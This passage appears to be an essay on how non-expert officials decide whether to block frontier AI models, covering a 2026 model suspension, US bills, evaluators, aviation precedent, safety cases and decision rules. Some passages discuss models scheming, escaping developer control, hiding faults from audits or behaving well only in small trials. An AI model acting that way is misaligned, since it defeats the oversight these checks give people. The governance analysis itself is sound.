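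Officials will not learn much from how the suspension turned out. Customers could see what they had lost during those nearly three weeks. But if the order stopped a foreign spy from using Fable, the public may never hear of it, and the result would look the same as if it had stopped nobody. A government that judged its experts by such outcomes would hear much more about the harm from false alarms than about the disasters it had prevented.

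### Voluntary testing and informal approval

Ten days before the suspension, Trump signed an order that seemed to rule out anything like it. Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* describes Executive Order 14409 as creating a voluntary system for vetting advanced models. The order required agencies to draw up a framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order explicitly did not authorise mandatory licences or permits for new models. The order also set up a clearinghouse for voluntary cooperation between government and industry on AI and cybersecurity, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

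The June suspension showed that a developer could submit a model for testing, release it with officials' apparent approval and still have to withdraw it three days later. Developers who noticed this would want officials' permission before their next release, even if the executive order called the process voluntary. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a proposal to license advanced models would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Informal approval is quick, and officials can adapt it as models change. But companies have no written rule for what they must prove, and outsiders cannot see whether officials ask the same of every company.

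In October Trump put an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force also set the December deadline for companies to hire auditors under the voluntary White House accord. Clayton is a corporate lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, and later served as the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. His background prepares him well to spot an auditor's conflict of interest, but does little to help him judge whether a search of a model's internal computations would have found hidden misbehaviour.

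The officials who handled the Anthropic case had not made careers in AI research. Lutnick ran Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial firm. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who joined the talks with Anthropic, is a lawyer and a former Republican Party official. Most senior officials in most governments have not made careers in AI research either, and this need not matter if they can tell which of their advisers to believe.

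### Four proposals for a power to block

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. Several bills would give the government clear power to block a model, and Anthropic has circulated a draft of its own.

The table compares four of them. A dash marks a point that Hashim and colleagues' comparison does not cover. Rep. Lori Trahan's office released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, but no bill text had followed a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER column therefore gives the detailed terms of the July version. Sen. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

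| | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may block a model | The commerce secretary | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The commerce secretary | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| On what showing | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or a preliminary one for up to 45 days | None, because a model needs approval before release | The model seems unacceptably dangerous, or poses a serious and immediate danger in an emergency | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
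| Who licenses or registers evaluators | An under secretary of commerce licenses them | – | The government sends its own evaluators | The Commerce Department registers them |
| Who pays the evaluators | The developer hires them | – | Presumably the government | The developer may, if the fee does not depend on the result |
| Who reviews the decision | An administrative hearing, then federal courts in Washington | – | The sponsors promise "due process" | The judge makes the decision in the first place |

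The FRONTIER terms come from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by Rep. Lori Trahan's office and from the July bill. The terms of Anthropic's draft come from CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The SAFE AI Act terms come from Hashim and colleagues and from *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) by Rep. Sara Jacobs' office.

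The July FRONTIER Act would have made the June dispute more orderly. Lutnick would have had to state the basis for his order and the conditions for lifting it. Anthropic would have had a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent, and could have demanded a quick hearing where Lutnick had to justify the order. But a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and can last 45 days, more than twice as long as the June suspension. The bill is also the exclusive route only for orders based on imminent catastrophic risk, so an official who cited concerns about exports might still try to use export law.

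Anthropic's draft would close that route by barring every federal agency and official except the Commerce Department from suspending a model. The department would first have to persuade a judge, and the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

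The two proposals could lead to opposite outcomes in the dispute between the director's pessimist and optimist, though neither would show which researcher was right. The pessimist has no example of the hidden misbehaviour she fears, and a judge would find it as hard as a jury to choose between them. Under the proposal that requires the government to show a judge an imminent danger, the release would probably go ahead. Under the MONITOR Act, the company would need approval first, so the same disagreement could keep the model off the market.

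Amodei has since gone further than his company's draft. On November 30 he published an outline that includes risk assessments before training, a government power to block unsafe models, and evaluators with "employee-like access" inside companies. He also suggested that developers might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Rep. Greg Casar and Sen. Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Under a ban, officials would not have to weigh the benefits of each such model, but someone would still have to decide which models people can control.

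### Who would license the evaluators?

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, goes furthest in defining what qualifies an evaluator. An applicant for a licence must submit the methods it would use and the technical qualifications of its staff. The under secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan is adequate. The largest developers must hire a licensed evaluator and give it unredacted records and access to staff. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must report it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

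To judge whether every element of such a plan is adequate, the under secretary would need to know what good alignment research looks like. The definition that creates the position mentions no qualifications, only that the commerce secretary appoints the under secretary. A critical post on the forum LessWrong is titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The bill does allow expert panels to advise on licences, but someone would have to choose the experts.

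Under the July text, evaluators would also make value judgments. They would assess whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation, which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It seems that citizens should decide how much benefit would justify a given risk, but the bill would leave much of that decision to a private organisation that the developer hires.

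An evaluator can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the fault and recommended a good enough remedy. Like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, this rule works only for faults that someone discovers. It might also encourage evaluators to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves.

The developer picks its evaluator from the licensed ones, as factories did under the old system in Gujarat. For the separate annual audit of whether a company follows its own safety policy, the bill forbids fees that depend on the result and any financial interest between the auditor and the company. An auditor who gives favorable reports could still expect to be hired again. The SAFE AI Act would avoid this by sending government evaluators into the companies to test models before internal use and before release.

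Writing a licensing rule also takes less time than training people to meet it. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that the market for evaluators under the July bill would take years to develop. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules and found that its most important requirements, including audits and tests for severe risks, relied on methods that do not yet exist. Most of the SAFE AI Act, including most of the system for judging when to halt a model, would take effect only after 18 months, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt one almost immediately.

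Small drafting choices can decide the outcome in other bills. The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency review new models for up to 60 days, but a company could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. An agency with too few experts to finish in time would therefore approve models by default. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Rep. Ted Lieu introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. It might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

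### Can governments employ their own experts?

Ministers with capable technical staff do not have to choose between two outside experts they don't know. Several governments have set up institutes to provide such staff. The best known, the UK AI Security Institute, received an initial £100 million from the British government in 2023 and had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. Its founders set it up to do research, not to regulate, so it could not give developers orders.

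The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, for which Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024, and took its present name in 2025. It tests models mainly through voluntary agreements with developers. The SAFE AI Act would give it much broader powers, including to limit how fast companies increase their models' abilities and to require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

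CAISI would need many more people for that, and would compete for them with companies that pay far better. Government experts do have two advantages over private evaluators. They do not need developers as clients, and some can see classified evidence of the kind Lutnick hinted at in his letter. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, who co-sponsored the American AI Security Act, says outside testers lack the security clearances and capacity to replace government reviews. But officials answer to politicians. If CAISI's staff had told Lutnick in June that the bypass was trivial, he could have issued the order anyway, and nobody outside would have known about their advice.

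Skilled staff may also find the work getting harder. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for frontier developers. She said oversight becomes more difficult as models grow more powerful because it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing."

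The European Union has tried to give its experts some independence from its politicians. Its AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts who can formally alert the European Commission if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then investigate, and restrict the model or have it withdrawn. In 2025, the Commission invited applications for up to 60 places on the panel, with renewable two-year terms. Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, evidence of scientific impact, and independence from any AI provider. Most places were for Europeans.

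These criteria are easy for an official to apply, but they are two of the signs Goldman listed for novices, credentials and freedom from interests, and they have the same weaknesses. Both of the director's researchers have the credentials, but if they worked for a developer they would fail on independence, and the panel would lose what they had learned there. The panel still has an advantage over a single adviser, because with up to 60 members it can include both optimists and pessimists, and the Commission can see when they disagree. But the Commission chose the members and decides whether to act on their alerts.

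### When the maker has the experts

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long faced a similar shortage. It cannot employ specialists in every part of every aircraft, so it lets some of a manufacturer's employees check designs on its behalf. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees belonged to the unit that did this work, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

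The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. It acted on the reading of a single sensor. The *Seattle Times* reported in 2019 that Boeing told the FAA in its safety analysis that MCAS could move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and some FAA engineers did not find out until after a crash. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, and 346 people died.

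The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found that Boeing had known years earlier that one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator when MCAS acted wrongly, and that the pilot described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

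The FAA had reason to delegate, because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best, just as an AI developer's staff know its models best. But the FAA's staff knew too little about MCAS to ask what had changed, and the employees who could have told them worked for a company in a hurry to compete with Airbus.

The FAA also acted too slowly on information it already had. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every three years. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. Governments can also act too quickly when they lack a good estimate. In June 2026, the Commerce Department shut down two AI models within days, on evidence it did not publish.

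Regulators in other countries relied heavily on the FAA's judgement when they approved the Boeing 737 MAX, so their approvals added little evidence that it was safe. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did. European regulators then reviewed it themselves before letting it fly again. They could do this because they had engineers, a simulator and an aircraft to test, and because investigators had recovered the flight recorders and knew what had gone wrong.

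In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual Boeing employees who act on the agency's behalf, instead of leaving the choice to the company. The FAA can do this because it has aeronautical engineers who can question a candidate about flight controls. An AI regulator with the same power would need staff who could question a candidate about alignment, and a minister would have to hire the first of them without any such staff to question them.

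## Which decision rules work when no expert can be verified?

The director will not find out by Thursday which of her researchers is right, and neither would a regulator in her place. She can still choose a decision rule that requires less trust in any one expert.

### How small must the risk be?

The director could set a limit on risk in the same way as citizens who weigh a dangerous release against a needless delay. If releasing a safe model gains B and releasing an unsafe one loses L, compared with holding the model back, release is worthwhile only if the probability *p* that the model is unsafe is low enough:

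*p* < B / (B + L)

If L is 1,000 times B, the risk has to be below about 0.1%. Suppose the optimist puts it at 0.01% and the pessimist at 10%. The director doesn't have to pick one of them. If she gives the pessimist's figure a 1% chance of being right and the optimist's the other 99%, her own estimate is:

0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.01% ≈ 0.11%

This is just over the limit, so she should vote to wait. To vote for release, she would have to be more than 99% sure that the optimist is right, and a novice who cannot follow the argument has no grounds for that much confidence. The result depends heavily on the ratio of L to B, though. If L were 100 times B, waiting would make sense only if she gave the pessimist at least about a 10% chance of being right. If L were ten times B, that threshold would be about 91%.

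One objection is that this rule gives control to whoever makes the most alarming claim. Someone who says the model is certain to cause a disaster can stop the model if the director thinks there is even a 0.1% chance they are right. Competitors might learn to hire such people.

But if he says the same about every model, his claim about this one isn't evidence, and the director can ignore him. That deals with cranks and hired alarmists, but not with the pessimist, who accepts the trial results and can explain what they might have missed. People can also exaggerate the benefits. An executive who says the model will cure cancer raises B, and a tenfold increase in B raises the acceptable risk almost tenfold.

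The board need not wait indefinitely. If the pessimist can name a test that would change her estimate, the board can hold the model until someone has run it. If she can't, the board will know no more in six months than it does now, and her objection would stop every later model too. The board could let untested warnings expire after a fixed time, but it would risk ignoring a true warning that nobody knew how to test.

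These replies weaken the objection without removing it. If a disaster is counted as 1,000 times worse than a delay, the rule comes close to banning frontier models, because for each one, some well-qualified researcher will probably put the risk at 10%. People who accept that ratio may accept a ban, but it would follow mostly from the ratio they chose rather than from anything they had learned about the model.

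### Five developers and one mistake

Other companies are making the same decision. Suppose five developers each consider releasing a similar model that is in fact unsafe, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the problem that arises when any member of a group can act alone, in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, it arises even when everyone wants what is best for all and errs towards optimism no more often than towards pessimism. The most optimistic person decides for the group, and the larger the group, the more that person tends to overestimate the benefits. In 1859, many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia. A grazier named Thomas Austin released some, thinking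 a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Each of the five developers would have to cut its own error rate to about 2% to bring the group's back down to 10%. Bostrom and colleagues recommend this kind of extra caution. In one version of their model, each of four developers should act only if its estimate of the benefit is at least as large as its typical error. Each developer has to know roughly how many others there are and trust them to be equally careful, but they don't need to talk to each other.

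Developers who can talk to each other could hold a majority vote and abide by it, even if they privately disagree with the result. American microbiologists did something similar in mid-1974, when they suspended recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together. Attendees at a conference in February 1975 agreed on guidelines. AI developers would find this harder because they compete for customers. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who could have built the technology but decided it was a bad idea.

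Bostrom and colleagues concede that history seems to count against their principle, since much progress came from people who defied their peers. Following the principle might have kept Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses the concession to defend acting alone. But even if acting alone has usually done good, that record offers little reassurance about a release whose worst outcome would be irreversible.

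The 41% figure assumes that the developers' errors are independent. If all five relied on the same faulty test, they would all be wrong at the same time, and an unsafe model would be released only 10% of the time. Shared errors therefore make the curse milder, but they make a panel of reviewers much less reliable.

### One veto or a majority?

If any one reviewer can veto a release, the most pessimistic one decides. Suppose five independent reviewers each miss a danger 30% of the time and raise a false alarm about a safe model 10% of the time. Together they would approve only about 0.2% of unsafe models (0.3⁵) but block about 41% of safe ones (1 − 0.9⁵).

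The table compares this rule with others. The third column shows the results if the reviewers share a theory that makes them all miss the same 10% of dangers, while each still misses 30% overall.

| Rule | Unsafe models that pass, independent errors | Unsafe models that pass, shared blind spot | Safe models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer decides | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| Any one of five can veto | 0.2% | 10% | 59% |
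| Two objections out of five block release | 3% | 11% | 92% |
| The majority of five decides | 16% | 17% | 99% |

With the blind spot, about 40 times as many unsafe models get past the veto, and the veto still stops 41% of safe models. Requiring two objections to stop a model protects almost as well when the blind spot is present and lets most safe models through, so it looks like a better rule if the reviewers have similar training.

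A shared blind spot can also make the panel's approval too weak to act on. Suppose one model in 100 is unsafe. If five independent reviewers all approve a model, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 0.004%, far below the director's limit of 0.1%. If the reviewers share the blind spot, the chance falls only to 0.17%, so she should still vote to wait. Adding reviewers who hold the same theory would not help, just as experts who copy each other add no evidence. But approval from a sixth reviewer who used a different method, and caught 70% of the dangers the others could not see, would lower the chance to about 0.06%, which is within her limit.

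The board needs to know that its reviewers do better than chance and how far their mistakes overlap, but not which reviewer is best. It could roughly measure the first two by giving the reviewers models with planted faults. It also has to watch who appoints them, because under a veto, someone who wants to stop every model needs only one seat on the panel. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have a veto, and Bostrom and colleagues presume that some of their vetoes reflect national interests.

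### Should the developer have to prove safety?

A panel could also refuse any model whose developer has not made a convincing case for its safety. The director's board, split three against three, would then hold the model back without anyone having to show that the pessimist was right. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 and that other dangerous industries followed.

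Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming. It reasoned that a model would need to be aware of its own situation and match the most skilled people at covert action, and its tests suggested that Gemini did not meet both conditions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined this argument, each working about one day a week for three months.

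The reviewers attacked the premise about covert action with examples that any director could follow. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and nobody had to hide anything. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing bad code, although that is below the reviewers' own minimum for severe harm, $1 billion in losses. They judged DeepMind's tests only weak evidence of how Gemini would behave in real use. They also couldn't tell what DeepMind counted as severe harm, or whether it had used the safety case when it decided to release the model. The reviewers deliberately looked for faults and had little contact with DeepMind, which may have had answers it did not publish.

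A safety case helps a novice only if somebody can recognise a gap in the argument. Writing out every premise makes gaps easier to spot, because some premises, like DeepMind's, are about things outsiders understand. But a novice could not have judged whether the tests measured what they were meant to, so the board still has to trust an expert to judge that.

Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers mostly write their safety cases after building the model. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers make careful choices throughout the design, and tests provide only part of the evidence. A safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision already made.

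*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system. AI systems can now write safety cases too. The paper proposes testing the decision-maker as well, by asking her to explain the argument, reason from it, predict what follows, challenge it, revise it, and list whatever she does not understand. It includes tests for a fictional robotics company, but nobody has taken them yet. The director would probably fail, and a board that put the burden of proof on the developer could treat her failure as a reason to wait.

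### Promises made in advance

A board that waits until a model is finished has to decide under pressure from customers and competitors. It could instead agree much earlier on what result would make it stop. Anthropic tried this in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which said the company would introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached certain levels of ability, and would pause if it could not do so in time.

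Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop the stronger protections it activated in May 2025 against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. But when Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February, it said the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended.

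The new version replaced some firm commitments with public goals that Anthropic grades itself on. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company dropped its promise to pause but did not weaken any existing safeguards. Semafor reports that an executive said making commitments alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". That is a serious argument, but Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and a promise to stop is only useful if it still holds when competitors keep going.

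One surviving threshold is reached when AI doubles the pace at which the abilities of Anthropic's models improve. In August the company reported a speed-up of less than twofold. METR analysed Anthropic's private figures and got 1.97, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the same test scores might show a speed-up of only 1.4, because one model came from an unusually large training run. METR also said that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

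On November 9, Anthropic published a document saying that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, although this was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's overall progress. But a novice who wanted to know whether the promise now applied could easily have been confused. Rodriguez adds that Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications.

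An advance commitment therefore needs a trigger that outsiders can observe. "Stop if research is twice as fast" is a poor trigger when plausible measurements of the speedup range from 1.3 to 3 times. "Do not release before an outside reviewer has published a report" is better because anyone can check it. The developer also should not be able to change the commitment alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, was the ninth version in under three years. Some revisions tightened the rules. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and has had to approve the reviewers.

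### Release a little at a time

The director's board could also release the model in stages instead of deciding everything on Thursday. Suppose a fault harms somebody once in every 100,000 uses, and customers would use the model 10 million times a day. A full release would harm about 1,000 people in ten days. If the company first admitted only 1% of customers, the fault would harm about ten people in that time, and the company would almost certainly have a chance to notice it and switch the model off.

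A small trial doesn't require anyone to trust either researcher, but it works only if the harm appears early and people can trace it to the model. A fault that appears once in a billion uses would have a 0.1% chance of appearing in the ten-day trial, but would appear about once every 100 days under full release. If its first appearance were a catastrophe, the trial would have falsely reassured the board. A model waiting for an opportunity to cause harm would also behave well in a small trial.

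Limiting the number of customers reduces some harms but not others. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice does less harm with fewer users, but a model that can break out of the company's servers could do so even with no customers, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. Staged release therefore has to begin with the company's own use of the model.

The suspension of Fable 5 shows why it helps to keep a release reversible. Anthropic could switch the model off for everyone because it had not published the weights. But the order to suspend it came only three days after the public release, so customers' use had given little evidence about whether the model was dangerous.

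### Who would insure it?

If courts make a developer pay for the harm it causes, the developer has a reason to investigate dangers that the board can't see. Liability adds no further incentive once the damage exceeds everything the company owns. Compulsory insurance would extend the incentive to larger losses, because an insurer with its own money at stake would have to express the risk as a price, which a novice can understand.

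However, the insurer also needs an expert to estimate the risk. Suppose a policy covers an accident costing $100 billion. If the yearly risk is 0.01%, as an optimist might say, the expected cost is $10 million a year. If it is 10%, the expected cost is $10 billion a year. Car insurers estimate risk from records of millions of accidents, but no insurer has comparable records of AI catastrophes.

Insurers seem reluctant to cover large losses from AI. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re, a large German company that insures other insurers, offers at most $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. The head of one AI insurer said that cover on the scale the biggest developers want "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic has warned investors that the insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to insure a catastrophic AI incident, according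 to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 US states. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* points out that some policies written specifically for AI exclude systems whose owner cannot explain them, which could rule out most frontier models.

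Insurers also rely on their customers having accidents at different times. If thousands of businesses use the same model and it fails, they may all claim at once. RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) identifies five ways AI losses could accumulate across different kinds of insurance.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes a narrow insurance requirement for the few frontier developers, covering only named catastrophes such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Under a broader requirement, these risks would share a small coverage limit with many others. The law would also have to ban developers from insuring themselves through companies they own, because no outsider would examine the risk. If no insurer would sell the coverage, the developers could form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers, as American nuclear operators did.

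A mutual would give each developer a financial reason to investigate the others, and its members, unlike most insurers, could understand what they found. However, the members might share blind spots, and all of them would profit from a low estimate of the risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests also selling catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens. The bonds' price would give the director an estimate of the risk from people who were not AI developers, though they might not know more than she did. The paper also proposes making the rest of the industry pay whatever a bankrupt developer could not.

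Insurance works best for smaller accidents that happen often enough for insurers to price them. Insurers often test an AI product before covering it, and a higher premium after a bad result gives the developer a reason to fix the fault. The premium for the catastrophe that worries the pessimist would mostly depend on which expert the insurer believed.

### Turning a dispute into a test

The director could have her two researchers attack each other's arguments under agreed rules. DeepMind's outside reviewers did part of this by writing three "counter-cases", or structured arguments against the developer's case. The reviewers argued that the case relied too heavily on its tests, on human oversight, and on checking the model but not the organisation that built it. They thought several rounds of argument with the developer might work better, but they completed only one.

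Some AI researchers have suggested reviewing each safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But the inventors of risk cases had meant them to replace safety cases, so the rejection is weak evidence against using the two together.

Debate alone may not bring the researchers closer to agreement, as the Forecasting Research Institute found in its 2023 experiment with worried and sceptical forecasters. The rules should therefore require both sides to agree beforehand on a test whose result the board can see, and on what each possible result would mean.

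The obvious choice for the director's researchers is the blind test of the optimist's search, using planted faults. Suppose she thinks, before considering his search, that there is a 1% chance of a hidden fault, and that the search never raises a false alarm. A clean result brings the risk below her limit of 0.1% only if the search finds at least 90% of such faults. If it found all of 29 planted faults, she could be about 95% confident that it meets this threshold, because a search that finds fewer than 90% of faults would find all 29 less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047).

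The board could agree on Thursday to release the model if the search finds all 29 planted faults. The pessimist might reasonably refuse, because she starts from a risk of 10%. For her, the search would have to find about 99% of hidden faults, and showing that with the same confidence would take more than 300 planted faults.
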